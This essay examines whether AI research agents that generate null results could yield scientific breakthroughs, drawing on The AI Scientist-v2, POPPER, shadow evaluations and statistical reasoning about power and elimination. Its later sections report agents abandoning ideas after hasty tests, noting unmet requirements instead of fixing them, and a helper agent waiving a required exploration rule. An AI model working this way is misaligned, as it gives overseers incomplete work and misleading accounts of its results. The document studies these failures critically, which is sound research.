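# Whether automating the discovery of null results and dead ends could lead to automated scientific advance

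## The question and the terms it uses

Automated research is the use of AI systems to form scientific hypotheses, design and run tests of them, and write up the results. For decades AI helped only with narrow parts of this work, such as working out chemical structures or searching for proofs. Large language models widened the range, because one model can read papers, write code and draft text. A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself. Many of the ideas these agents try fail, and the agents can now find and report such failures in large numbers and at little expense. The question is whether a system that can do this can also produce breakthroughs.

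A well-documented early case is a paper about an idea that failed. In 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and academics in Canada and Britain submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invites negative results and accounts of what goes wrong in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which. According to the technical report by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), one of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it.

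The successful paper concerned compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, at which neural networks are often poor. The system proposed adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L_total = L_main + λ · L_comp

Here L_main is the ordinary error on the task, L_comp is the average squared change in the network's internal state from one input symbol to the next, and λ sets the weight of the L_comp penalty. The reasoning was that a network whose state changes little at each step would learn to build a whole out of parts. The system trained small networks on 1,000 sums such as 3+4 and tested them on 200 more. Without the penalty, the networks got about 84 per cent right. Raising λ reduced L_comp but did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and the system reported this negative result.

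Reviewers liked the clear account of a failure, though they wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked. The human team then checked the code and found a problem that neither published review had raised. When the team regenerated the data, about 57 per cent of the test sums also appeared in the training set, so the test partly measured memorisation. The code also applied the penalty to the vectors that stand for the input symbols, not to the network's hidden state, as the text described. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against the idea than a reader might infer from the review scores.

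People supplied the workshop's theme, chose which of the system's ideas to pursue, and selected one manuscript per idea from several complete attempts. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that the accepted paper came from one of 25 ideas, one of 8 experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups. A rejected paper on detecting crop pests came from one of 136 ideas. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. The team argues that this filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same papers anyway, along with many worse ones. That is a fair point about authorship, but someone would still have had to find the good manuscript among the rest, and in this experiment people did that. The team also said that it wanted to know whether the system could produce one paper that passed, and that it had not measured how often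 it would.

The workshop's acceptance rate also matters, since it accepted 70 per cent of submissions while the main ICLR conference accepted 32 per cent. The team reviewed its three papers by the main conference's standards and judged none of them good enough. It withdrew the paper that had passed review, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) concedes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. It also defends the choice of workshop, arguing that science suffers when negative results have no reliable place to appear.

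The fuller account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. It added an Automated Reviewer to measure quality at scale. A language model writes five reviews of a paper and then merges them into a decision. When tested against real decisions at ICLR, the Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) of 69 per cent. Human reviewers had managed 66 per cent in an earlier experiment at a different conference. The two made different mistakes. The Automated Reviewer accepted 45 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers.

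The Automated Reviewer's scores for the system's papers rose with newer language models and with more computing per paper. This trend probably matters more for this question than the 2025 result, which came from a system that wrote its code with a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the Automated Reviewer scores papers leniently, and Lu and colleagues left open how far AI systems can produce ideas resembling science's great conceptual leaps.

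### How a research agent works

Most research agents repeat roughly the same loop. The agent proposes an idea, plans a test, runs it, judges the outcome, records it and chooses what to try next.

People set the area in which an agent proposes ideas. The AI Scientist-v2 received a description of the workshop, wrote proposals that read like short abstracts, and searched a database of papers for earlier work on the same ideas. A question's hypothesis space is all the ideas that anyone could try on it, and an agent proposes only a small part of that space.

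In planning, the agent chooses the data, a baseline for comparison, and a measure of success. These choices can determine the outcome before any experiment starts. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a trial in which The AI Scientist-v2 wrote 1,000 research ideas with access to the best existing results on each benchmark (a standard test with a score). When the system named a benchmark, it markedly favoured those on which existing methods already scored well. In a comparison group of 1,000 ideas written without that information, the choices were spread more evenly between easy and hard benchmarks.

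The agent then writes a program and runs it. If the program crashes, The AI Scientist-v2 stores the error message and may repair the fault later. A crash doesn't show whether the idea was good, and crashes used to be common. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the system's first version, found that five of twelve ideas never ran because of coding errors. Another experiment ran but was worthless because its code left a setting at 2 throughout, instead of comparing the four planned values from 2 to 5.

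In The AI Scientist-v2, a language model uses the scores, the course of training and the plots to pick the most promising attempt. The system also repeats selected experiments from different random starting points to measure how much the results vary by chance. It records the settings it has tried so that it does not repeat them. Next, it either repairs a broken attempt, with a probability fixed in advance, or refines the most promising of the attempts that ran. It repeats this process through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributed.

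In that system, the agent could learn from a failed experiment how to improve the next experiment on the same idea, but the failure of a whole idea did not affect which idea came next. The prompt for new ideas, which Yamada and colleagues published in full, lists the earlier proposals and asks for one that differs from them, but contains no experimental results.

Newer agents make more of the choices. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) distinguishes setting the research area, formulating a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to report. In the workshop experiment, people set the area, picked among the system's questions, and selected the outputs. Fujimura gave an ordinary coding agent an area in a sentence or two and let it formulate the question. The agent writes at least twelve candidate questions, scores them, sends the best five to a different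 model for criticism, and records its plan before it runs the experiments. Fujimura reported every run of the finished system, good or bad, so no person selected which outputs to report.

### Null results, dead ends, hits and breakthroughs

A null result is a result that shows no sign of the effect the test was meant to detect. For example, a baker who wants bread that stays soft for longer might add mashed potato to one batch of dough, leave it out of another, and find that the loaves are equally stale after four days.

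If she gives up on potato, she is treating it as a dead end, a line of research not worth pursuing. A single null result may not be enough to show that. Perhaps potato works, but she used too little or baked one batch too long. Potato would then be a mistaken dead end, a sound idea abandoned because of a weak or badly executed test. An agent that runs thousands of tests can produce thousands of mistaken dead ends, and they look just like the real ones in its records.

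The hit rate is the share of tried ideas that succeed. If the baker tries forty changes to her recipe and two keep the bread soft for an extra day, her hit rate is 5 per cent. For research agents, the figure depends heavily on what counts as success. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes generating about ten ideas to get one improvement on a given published paper. It also cites another system that produced some 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to genuine innovations, a hit rate of roughly 0.4 per cent.

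The verifier is whatever decides that a result is right. The baker's verifier is her thumb, which she presses into the loaf. A food laboratory would use an instrument to measure the force needed to compress the loaf, and might find that one of her two successes had in fact failed. In other fields the verifier may be a proof checker, a benchmark score, an experiment or an expert. Experts still make the final check on much of the work of research agents. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed by Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start their day by reviewing the experiments that their agents ran overnight. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, a talk at the same ICLR workshop, Yamada named the time needed to verify the system's output as one of the remaining challenges.

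A breakthrough is a result that is correct and new, and that changes what others in the field can do or think. Even if both of the baker's hits are real, one of them, adding more butter, is not a breakthrough because bakers everywhere already do it. A cheap method that kept any loaf fresh for a month would qualify if other bakers could use it. Acceptance at a workshop is a much lower standard, and Sakana AI itself called the ideas in its three papers preliminary.

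### The argument for "yes"

The people who build these systems tend to be optimistic about where they lead. In UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the project's senior researchers, imagines communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on the system's earlier ones, without end. Sakana AI points to a pattern in machine learning in which a capability that works at all, even with clear flaws, soon passes the human level with more computing and better models. Neither explains how a machine that mostly produces failures would come to produce breakthroughs. The steps below reconstruct the reasoning that would be needed, with the main doubt about each.

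Premise 1 is that a system that recognises failures will also recognise successes. The argument is that both judgements rest on the same test, so an agent able to see that a penalty did not raise accuracy would also see if it did. However, a judge can be right about most ideas by rejecting them all. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a rule that rejected every paper, and so found no good ones, was correct 65 per cent of the time, as often as the Automated Reviewer.

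The second premise is that failures show where to look next. Each idea an agent rules out leaves fewer to try, and a pattern among the failures may point towards ideas that would work. But a hypothesis space can be so large, and its ideas so loosely connected, that a thousand failures barely advance the search.

Premise 3 is that large numbers of cheap trials will turn up rare successes. The first version of The AI Scientist produced papers for about $10 to $15 each, and at that price even a hit rate well below 1 per cent looks affordable. But checking results may not get cheaper as trials do, so producing many more candidates may only move the bottleneck to verification.

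The fourth premise is that some of the ideas tried would be breakthroughs. Language models are trained on much of the published literature and can combine ideas from fields whose specialists rarely meet. But more runs don't necessarily produce more kinds of idea. Yamada and colleagues found in 2026 that their system often produced very similar ideas in different runs.

Conclusion: A system that automates the discovery of null results and dead ends can, with enough trials, automate scientific advance.

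The premises are not equally essential. If the ideas tried don't include a breakthrough, more trials or better judgement will not produce one. If they do include one but the agent fails to recognise it, it stays in the records among the failures until a person happens to notice it. Learning from failure is less essential, at least in principle, because a blind search through the same ideas would eventually find the same breakthrough. In practice, that search could take longer than anyone would fund. Each premise may also hold in one field and fail in another, since fields differ greatly in the cost of a trial and the reliability of the verifier.

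## When a failed test rules an idea out

Suppose 1 per cent of the ideas in some field work. A program that rejects every idea without running any experiments is right 99 per cent of the time but discovers nothing. If we judged it only by the share of bad ideas it rejects, it would get a perfect score.

Premise 1 was that a system that recognises failures will also recognise successes, since both judgements rest on the same test. They do, but a test has two error rates, and one can be excellent while the other is terrible. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of wrong ideas that the test passes. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size when it exists. If π is the share of ideas that work, then the share of verdicts that are correct is

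accuracy = π × power + (1 − π) × (1 − α)

When π is 0.01, power can add at most one percentage point to the total. Take a real test with 80 per cent power and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and run it on 1,000 ideas of which 10 work. It finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly passes about 50 of the rest, so it is right about 95 per cent of the time. That is a lower score than the program gets for rejecting everything. (False positives pile up over many trials, a problem for "What more trials buy".)

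One existing AI agent comes very close to the program that rejects everything. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on hypotheses about which genes regulate interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. Twenty of the hypotheses had support from laboratory gene-editing screens. For another fifty, the data were shuffled so that no real relationship remained. An ordinary agent, which alternated between reasoning and running code, approved none of the false hypotheses and about 1 per cent of the true ones. In a field where 1 per cent of ideas work, that agent would be right 99 per cent of the time. POPPER, the system the paper introduces, approved 58 per cent of the true hypotheses and 8 per cent of the false ones, so in the same field it would be right only 91 per cent of the time.

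A long list of correctly identified failures is therefore weak evidence that an agent can find successes. To test whether it can, someone has to give it ideas that work and count how many it approves.

### What a null result leaves standing

How far a null result counts against an idea depends on how often the test would give a null result even if the idea were right. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

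P(right | null) = P(right) × P(null | right) / P(null)

Say an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the test has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, so that a wrong idea gives a null result 95 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent power, a right idea gives a null result 20 per cent of the time. After a null result, the chance that the idea is right is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.875 = 2.3 per cent

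With 20 per cent power, the same calculation gives 0.080 / 0.935, or 8.6 per cent. That is only slightly below the 10 per cent the idea started at, so the agent has learned almost nothing from the weak test.

In the next case, power is again 80 per cent, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the code has a fault that makes it always return a null result. A right idea then gives a null result with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44, and a wrong one with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.965. After a null result, the idea still has a 4.8 per cent chance of being right, about twice what it would be if the code were sound.

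| Test | Chance that the idea is right after a null result | Right ideas abandoned, out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power | 2.3% | 20 |
| 80% power, 30% chance of faulty code | 4.8% | 44 |
| 20% power | 8.6% | 80 |

The last column matters most for discovery. An agent whose tests have 20 per cent power can be right about more than nine in ten of its dead ends and still discard four-fifths of the good ideas it tests.

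Repeating a test helps if the errors are independent. A single null result at 80 per cent power lowers the probability that the idea is true to 2.3 per cent, and a second lowers it to 0.5 per cent. At 20 per cent power, it takes nine null results in a row to reach 2.3 per cent. But an agent that reruns faulty code also repeats the fault. If both runs at 80 per cent power share code that has a 30 per cent chance of being broken, the same two null results lower the probability only to 3.8 per cent.

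### Informative null results and equivalence testing

A null result is informative if the test would probably have found the effect had it been there. One way to judge this is to calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that the test would find with a given probability, usually 80 per cent. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) does this for an experiment in which AI agents traded in markets, some of them instructed to act strategically. The instructions made no significant difference. In the hardest version of the market, the typical error was 0.69 on the study's scale and the test could detect a change of 0.36, so the null result was informative. In an easier version, the typical error was 0.28 and the smallest detectable change was 0.38, so even if the instructions had removed the error completely, the change would have been too small for the test to detect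 reliably.

A measured difference of zero can be just as uninformative. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how agents recover when a tool fails without warning, found a difference of exactly zero in a comparison on 50 pairs of tasks, but the comparison could reliably detect only differences of 23 percentage points or more.

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Failing to contradict it isn't evidence for it. An equivalence test instead starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tests both the claim that the true effect is −Δ or lower and the claim that it is +Δ or higher. If the data reject both claims at the 5 per cent level, the researcher can conclude that any effect is too small to matter.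 Both claims are rejected exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

The baker from the previous section might decide that potato is worth the trouble only if it keeps bread soft for at least 12 hours longer. Suppose she measures a gain of 1 hour, with an interval from −4 to +6 hours. At that dose, potato is a dead end. If the same 1-hour gain came with an interval from −20 to +22 hours, potato might still provide the 12 hours she wants. An agent that cares only about improvements can check just the upper limit.

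The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the data, since any result would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as much data. Agents can thus rule out large effects with little data, but ruling out small effects still takes a lot, however cheap the agent's own labour is. Sometimes it is sensible not to run an experiment at all. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of language models that train on their own output, explains that a comparison needed about 249 informative events in each group. One possible extra experiment would have supplied 60 to 90, so the researchers left it out because a null result would have been uninformative.

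Collecting enough data doesn't fix a broken measurement, so experimenters also use positive controls, in which they run the same procedure on an effect they know exists. If the procedure misses it, the procedure is at fault. A positive control isn't enough by itself either. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study that used physiological recordings, the controls passed and one analysis returned a clean null result. A later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

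### Opposite findings on vitamin D

Without such checks, a null result can depend on what the agent was looking for. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same data from a large American health survey of 2017–2018. They told Agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B to find no correlation. The agents could decide whom to include, how to weight people, which other factors to adjust for and how to construct the depression score, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

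Both agents did as they were told. Agent A found that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.068 to −0.023 and a p-value of 0.0006. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) Agent B found that each extra 1 nmol/L was associated with a score 0.0005 points higher, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060 and a p-value of 0.855.

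These conclusions conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. Agent A reported its result per 10 nmol/L and Agent B per 1 nmol/L. On Agent A's scale, Agent B's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes Agent A's estimate of −0.045, so Agent B's null result doesn't rule out the effect that Agent A found. The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, and anyone who regards a tenth of a point per 10 nmol/L as negligible could use an equivalence test to conclude from either analysis that the association is too small to matter.

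The demonstration shows that an agent can move a result between "significant" and "not significant" through choices that each look reasonable. Fa and Culjak asked for the opposite answers, so it doesn't show how often agents do this without being told to.

### What else a failed test can refute

Even a precise and honest test may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the idea. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951. A prediction follows from a hypothesis, H, only together with auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about the instruments, the conditions and the background theory:

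1. If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, the test will show the effect.
2. The test does not show the effect.
3. So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

A failed test shows that the theory or an assumption used to test it is wrong, but logic alone does not identify which. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they again looked for an unknown planet, but this time Newton's theory was wrong.

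An agent's auxiliary assumptions are more mundane, such as that its code does what the idea requires, that the settings suit the idea and that the data could show the effect. The first assumption was false in the AI Scientist-v2's paper on compositional generalisation, because the code applied the penalty to the wrong part of the network.

The Bayesian example shows why agents can easily miss such faults. The code had a 30 per cent chance of being broken before the test, and a null result raises that chance only to 33 per cent. Most ideas fail anyway, so a competent agent expects a null result and has little reason to suspect its code. If nine in ten ideas were right, a null result would raise the chance of a fault to 61 per cent, and the agent would have good reason to check.

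*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with research agents, reports that agents often take a crash as proof that an approach doesn't work. In one case, an agent ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It later found that the code was building a large matrix unnecessarily, and once this was fixed, the method clearly beat the baseline. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists other reasons agents miss those findings: using too few samples, leaving out a control, or running the right experiment and failing to notice the trend.

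The largest collection of cases comes from *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026. It reports a contest in which 18 models, working as agents, made 153 attempts to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The models mostly found the same ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a single run. One of them, Grok 4.5, twice dropped row normalisation, a useful technique, because of scaling errors in its own code.

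Stronger models treated a failed test as evidence only about the recipe they had tested. After other parts of the recipe had changed, Opus 5 retried a setting that had not helped earlier and got a new record from it. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. An agent that rules out each change after it fails alone will never find such a pair.

Careful measurement also gave some agents more statistical power without extra compute. The organisers deliberately didn't tell them that repeating a run from the same random starting point gives slightly different results. In 42 runs the agents discovered this, and found that the results varied much less than they did between different starting points. By comparing two recipes from the same starting point, they could detect differences that an ordinary comparison would have missed.

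Outsiders can rarely investigate an agent's failures this way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems and found that code was available for 83 per cent of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38 per cent. A reader who has only the report of a failure usually can't tell whether the idea was at fault.

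### The shadow evaluations

Prime Intellect's agents always had a score that showed whether they were improving. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a project led from Princeton University, examines what agents do with failed tests when they have no score. The team gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent could not have met the answers in training or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

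One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when TabPFN became less accurate on new data, without using the correct answers. The design also had to use a property specific to that type of model.

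The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and work for long periods. Each had six days, $3,000 in API credits for the model, further credits for computing, and access to the web and several AI reviewers. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the team granted after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated as weak rejects. The team also patched a software fault and asked for more readable rewrites, but otherwise the agents worked alone.

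The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. Neither the engineering nor the first ideas were the problem. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every fault they met, and both graders thought the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ones.

The agents then "falsified" those hypotheses on small datasets they had written by hand or generated artificially. Because each agent began with its most ambitious idea, a run of hasty rejections left it with its least interesting one. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but never changed its approach again. It argued that no signal inside the model could support a better alarm, and wrote a paper about that negative result. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration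 but stopped after five, when it had some basic positive results from the first of three methods and had ignored the other two. It also gave up its main planned claim after an early null result, and used much of its compute to show that a negative finding held in larger models too.

Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, called the agent's reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. But Nguyen also confirmed from experience in the field that the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent's null results were probably correct, but it mistakenly treated a handful of them as proof of a dead end. With Grok 4.5's lost technique, by contrast, the idea was good and the test was broken. Kirgis and colleagues did not test the abandoned ideas properly, so their experiment shows that the agents abandoned ideas on poor evidence, but not that any particular idea would have worked.

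Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found, including a general claim based on only six failed statistics. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their conclusions. They routinely gave other jobs to helper agents with no memory of the failed approach, but rarely used such helpers to start again. Both runs ended with more than half of the API credits unspent.

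These reviews raise the same problem as the program that rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so they cannot tell whether the AI reviewer was judging quality or would have rejected any paper. Giving it some good papers, such as the two originals, would help settle this. By contrast, a separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, wrongly recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

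The agents reported their failures, and the team found no sign that they had hidden or distorted results. The agents may have checked positive results more strictly than negative ones. When a late experiment seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The published account mentions no similar check on the six early failures.

To see whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own program for running agents. This agent did better in finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and had little left to test any of them properly. It too reported a negative result from experiments with too little statistical power. The team did not repeat the personality task.

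Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents give up too early, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and because they had answered the same questions themselves, they may have preferred their own approach. The task required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that nothing had worked, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The core team has publicly doubted that runaway AI self-improvement is close, and it acknowledges that this could have influenced its choices. Still, the grades were so low that bias probably doesn't explain them.

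The same habits appear in larger samples. *Into the Unknown* (2026) inspected 64 submissions from nine agents and found that agents repeatedly noticed they had missed a requirement, then wrote down the shortfall instead of fixing it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents in 13 areas of computer science and named experimental rigour as their main weakness. Agents also misread null results in an experiment with 936 agents, described in "Open-ended research without a score".

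### Making falsification a required step

An optimist can reply that these are bad habits and that designers can build better ones into the system. Fa and Culjak note that scientists have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but each extra check takes time they could spend writing the paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with little effort, it can produce an attempted refutation with little effort too. They propose that no claim from an agent's data analysis should count as complete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it.

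POPPER, the system that Huang and colleagues tested on interleukin-2, already works roughly this way. One agent takes a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2", and designs a test of a narrower claim that should follow from it. This agent has access to the data's column names but not the values, so it cannot choose a test to fit them. A second model checks that the test is relevant. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.

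POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that it can multiply from one test to the next:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

In the published ZAP70 example, κ is 0.5, so the first test's p-value of 1.0 halved the running total from 1 to 0.5. The second test gave a p-value of 0.0088, which multiplied the total by about 5.3, to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave 0.00047, and the total reached 30.78. With a permitted false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the system approves a hypothesis once the total reaches 1/0.1 = 10, so it approved this one. The formula gives 30.78 only if the third test also halved the total, so the system seems to have counted a test with no p-value as evidence against the idea.

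The threshold works because, if there is no real effect, the total is at most 1 on average. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 cannot reach 10 more than a tenth of the time. This holds even if the system checks the total after every test to decide whether to continue, which would invalidate an ordinary series of p-values. Across three sets of hypotheses, POPPER's actual false-positive rates were 8 to 10 per cent, compared with 17 to 31 per cent when Huang and colleagues combined the p-values by an older method. Without the relevance check, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose from 8 to 34 per cent.

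POPPER, however, tries to falsify the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. Success gives it evidence for the idea, while failure leads it to label the idea "unvalidated", which is much weaker than refuting it. Its guarantee covers false positives but not missed discoveries. Its power was 58 to 64 per cent, so it failed to validate 36 to 42 of every 100 true hypotheses. An idea with a 10 per cent chance of being right would still have a 4 to 5 per cent chance after POPPER had failed to validate it, about the same as after the test with unreliable code.

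When the team allowed more tests, POPPER's power rose and its false-positive rate stayed under control, so running more tests can reduce the number of good ideas it misses. These results come mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between POPPER and nine computational biologists and describe the performance as comparable, but a null result with nine people cannot establish equivalence. POPPER was nearly ten times faster than the biologists.

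A required test also helps only if the agent interprets the result correctly. Misread p-values were the most common cause of POPPER's failures, at 36 per cent. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that took high p-values to mean strong significance, and so treated null results as positive. So far, POPPER has only analysed existing data. Fa and Culjak argue that attempts to refute an idea have to include new experiments, because reanalysis alone cannot distinguish between explanations that fit the same data equally well.

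For the reply to cover dead ends, agents must also justify their rejections. Prime Intellect's contest required eight training runs before an agent could claim a record, but an agent could abandon an idea after one. Most of the safeguards above have the same asymmetry, because they guard against claiming too much. A system could require a positive control and a power calculation before an agent could label an idea a dead end, and record the conditions under which the idea failed so that a later agent would know when to try again. Requiring eight runs for every rejection would take a lot of compute, since most ideas do fail. The better models in the contest compromised by repeating borderline tests three times and doing eight runs only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

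Such rules have to be part of the program that runs the agent, because instructions are not enough. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a helper agent waive the rule, and the exploration still ended early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, found that agents often recognized that a result was flawed but did nothing about it. A system can fix this by refusing to accept a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. The same study identifies a harder case, in which an agent never considers a second hypothesis. Its records then contain nothing to compare with the first, and no automatic check can detect what is missing. A strict rule could have stopped the TabPFN agent from declaring that no better alarm was possible, but the agent would still have had to think of a seventh approach.

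## What failures reveal about where success lies

An agent can judge every failed test correctly and still not know what to try next, as happened with the TabPFN agent. Premise 2 was that failures show where to look. An agent might use them to find the answer by elimination, or to learn which kinds of ideas tend to fail and choose better ones.

### Elimination

Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, all equally likely, and exactly one is right. An agent that tests them one at a time will need about 512 tests on average. If it can find tests that each rule out half of the remaining answers, it needs only 10, because 1,024 halved ten times is 1.

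Information theory measures the difference in bits. A result that cuts the number of equally likely candidates from N to M yields

information = log₂(N / M) bits

Finding one answer among 1,024 therefore takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, and each halving test supplies 1 bit. In the one-at-a-time search, the first failure cuts the list to 1,023 and yields 0.0014 bits. The agent needs 512 such failures to learn as much as it would from one halving test. On a list of a million candidates, a thousand failures yield a total of 0.0014 bits. The number of failures an agent has collected is therefore a poor measure of its progress.

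Halving tests are possible when many candidates rest on the same assumption. Suppose half of the baker's ideas for keeping bread soft would work by stopping the loaf from drying out. She can seal an ordinary loaf in an airtight bag, and if it goes stale just as fast as an unsealed one, she can drop all of those ideas without trying any.

A halving search needs fewer tests than a one-at-a-time search, but a mistaken failure makes the agent discard half the remaining candidates instead of one. If each halving test is wrong one time in ten and the agent never rechecks, all ten results are right only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

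The American biophysicist John Platt thought that all of science should work by elimination of this kind. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields, and put it down mainly to method. Scientists in the fast fields, he argued, applied the same steps to every problem:

1. Devise several alternative hypotheses.
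2. Devise a crucial experiment, whose possible outcomes each exclude one or more of them.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Repeat the procedure on the possibilities that remain.

Platt compared this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at each fork, and claimed that no method of exploring the unknown is faster. One of his examples is the copying of DNA. When James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA has two strands, they left open whether the strands stay together when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled the strands with isotopes of different density and showed that they separate, which ruled out every account in which they stay together. Platt also quoted the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that there were only about five ways cells could make proteins, and that a few experiments would distinguish them.

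Critics have since objected that Platt idealised his favourite fields and simplified their history, but his own concession matters more for automated research. He wrote that devising the hypotheses and the experiments takes "intellectual inventions", and he offered no procedure for making them. Elimination searches a list efficiently, but someone first has to write the list and notice which candidates share an assumption. Szilard assumed that he and his colleagues could think of all five ways.

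### When the answer is not on the list

Platt mentions Karl Popper's point that a later explanation may always turn out to be as good as the current one or better. In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford developed this into a systematic objection, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported another theory equally well that nobody had thought of yet. Much of his evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. If scientists are usually in this position, a theory can still be false after every known rival has been ruled out.

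The effect on a search is easy to calculate. Suppose there is only an even chance that the right answer is among the 1,024 candidates, and the agent then clears half of them. The answer had a 1/4 chance of being in the half that the agent cleared, a 1/4 chance of being in the other half, and a 1/2 chance of being on neither. The agent has now excluded the first possibility, so

P(on the list | half cleared) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

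More generally, if the chance was p at the start and the agent has cleared a fraction f of the list, the chance is p(1 − f) / (1 − pf). With p = 1/2:

| Share of the list cleared | Chance that the answer is on the list |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Each remaining candidate becomes more likely as the agent rules out the others, but more slowly than it would if the list were complete. Once the agent has ruled out half the list, each remaining candidate's chance has risen by a third, whereas on a complete list it would have doubled.

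The last remaining candidate is the most misleading case. Suppose the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely candidates and tests half of the remaining ones at each step. After ten negative results, one candidate is left. If the list was certain to contain the answer, that candidate must be right. If there was only a 50% chance that the list contained the answer, the candidate's chance of being right is 1 in 1,025, because an answer missing from the list would have produced the same ten negatives. The agent has to test the last candidate directly before accepting it.

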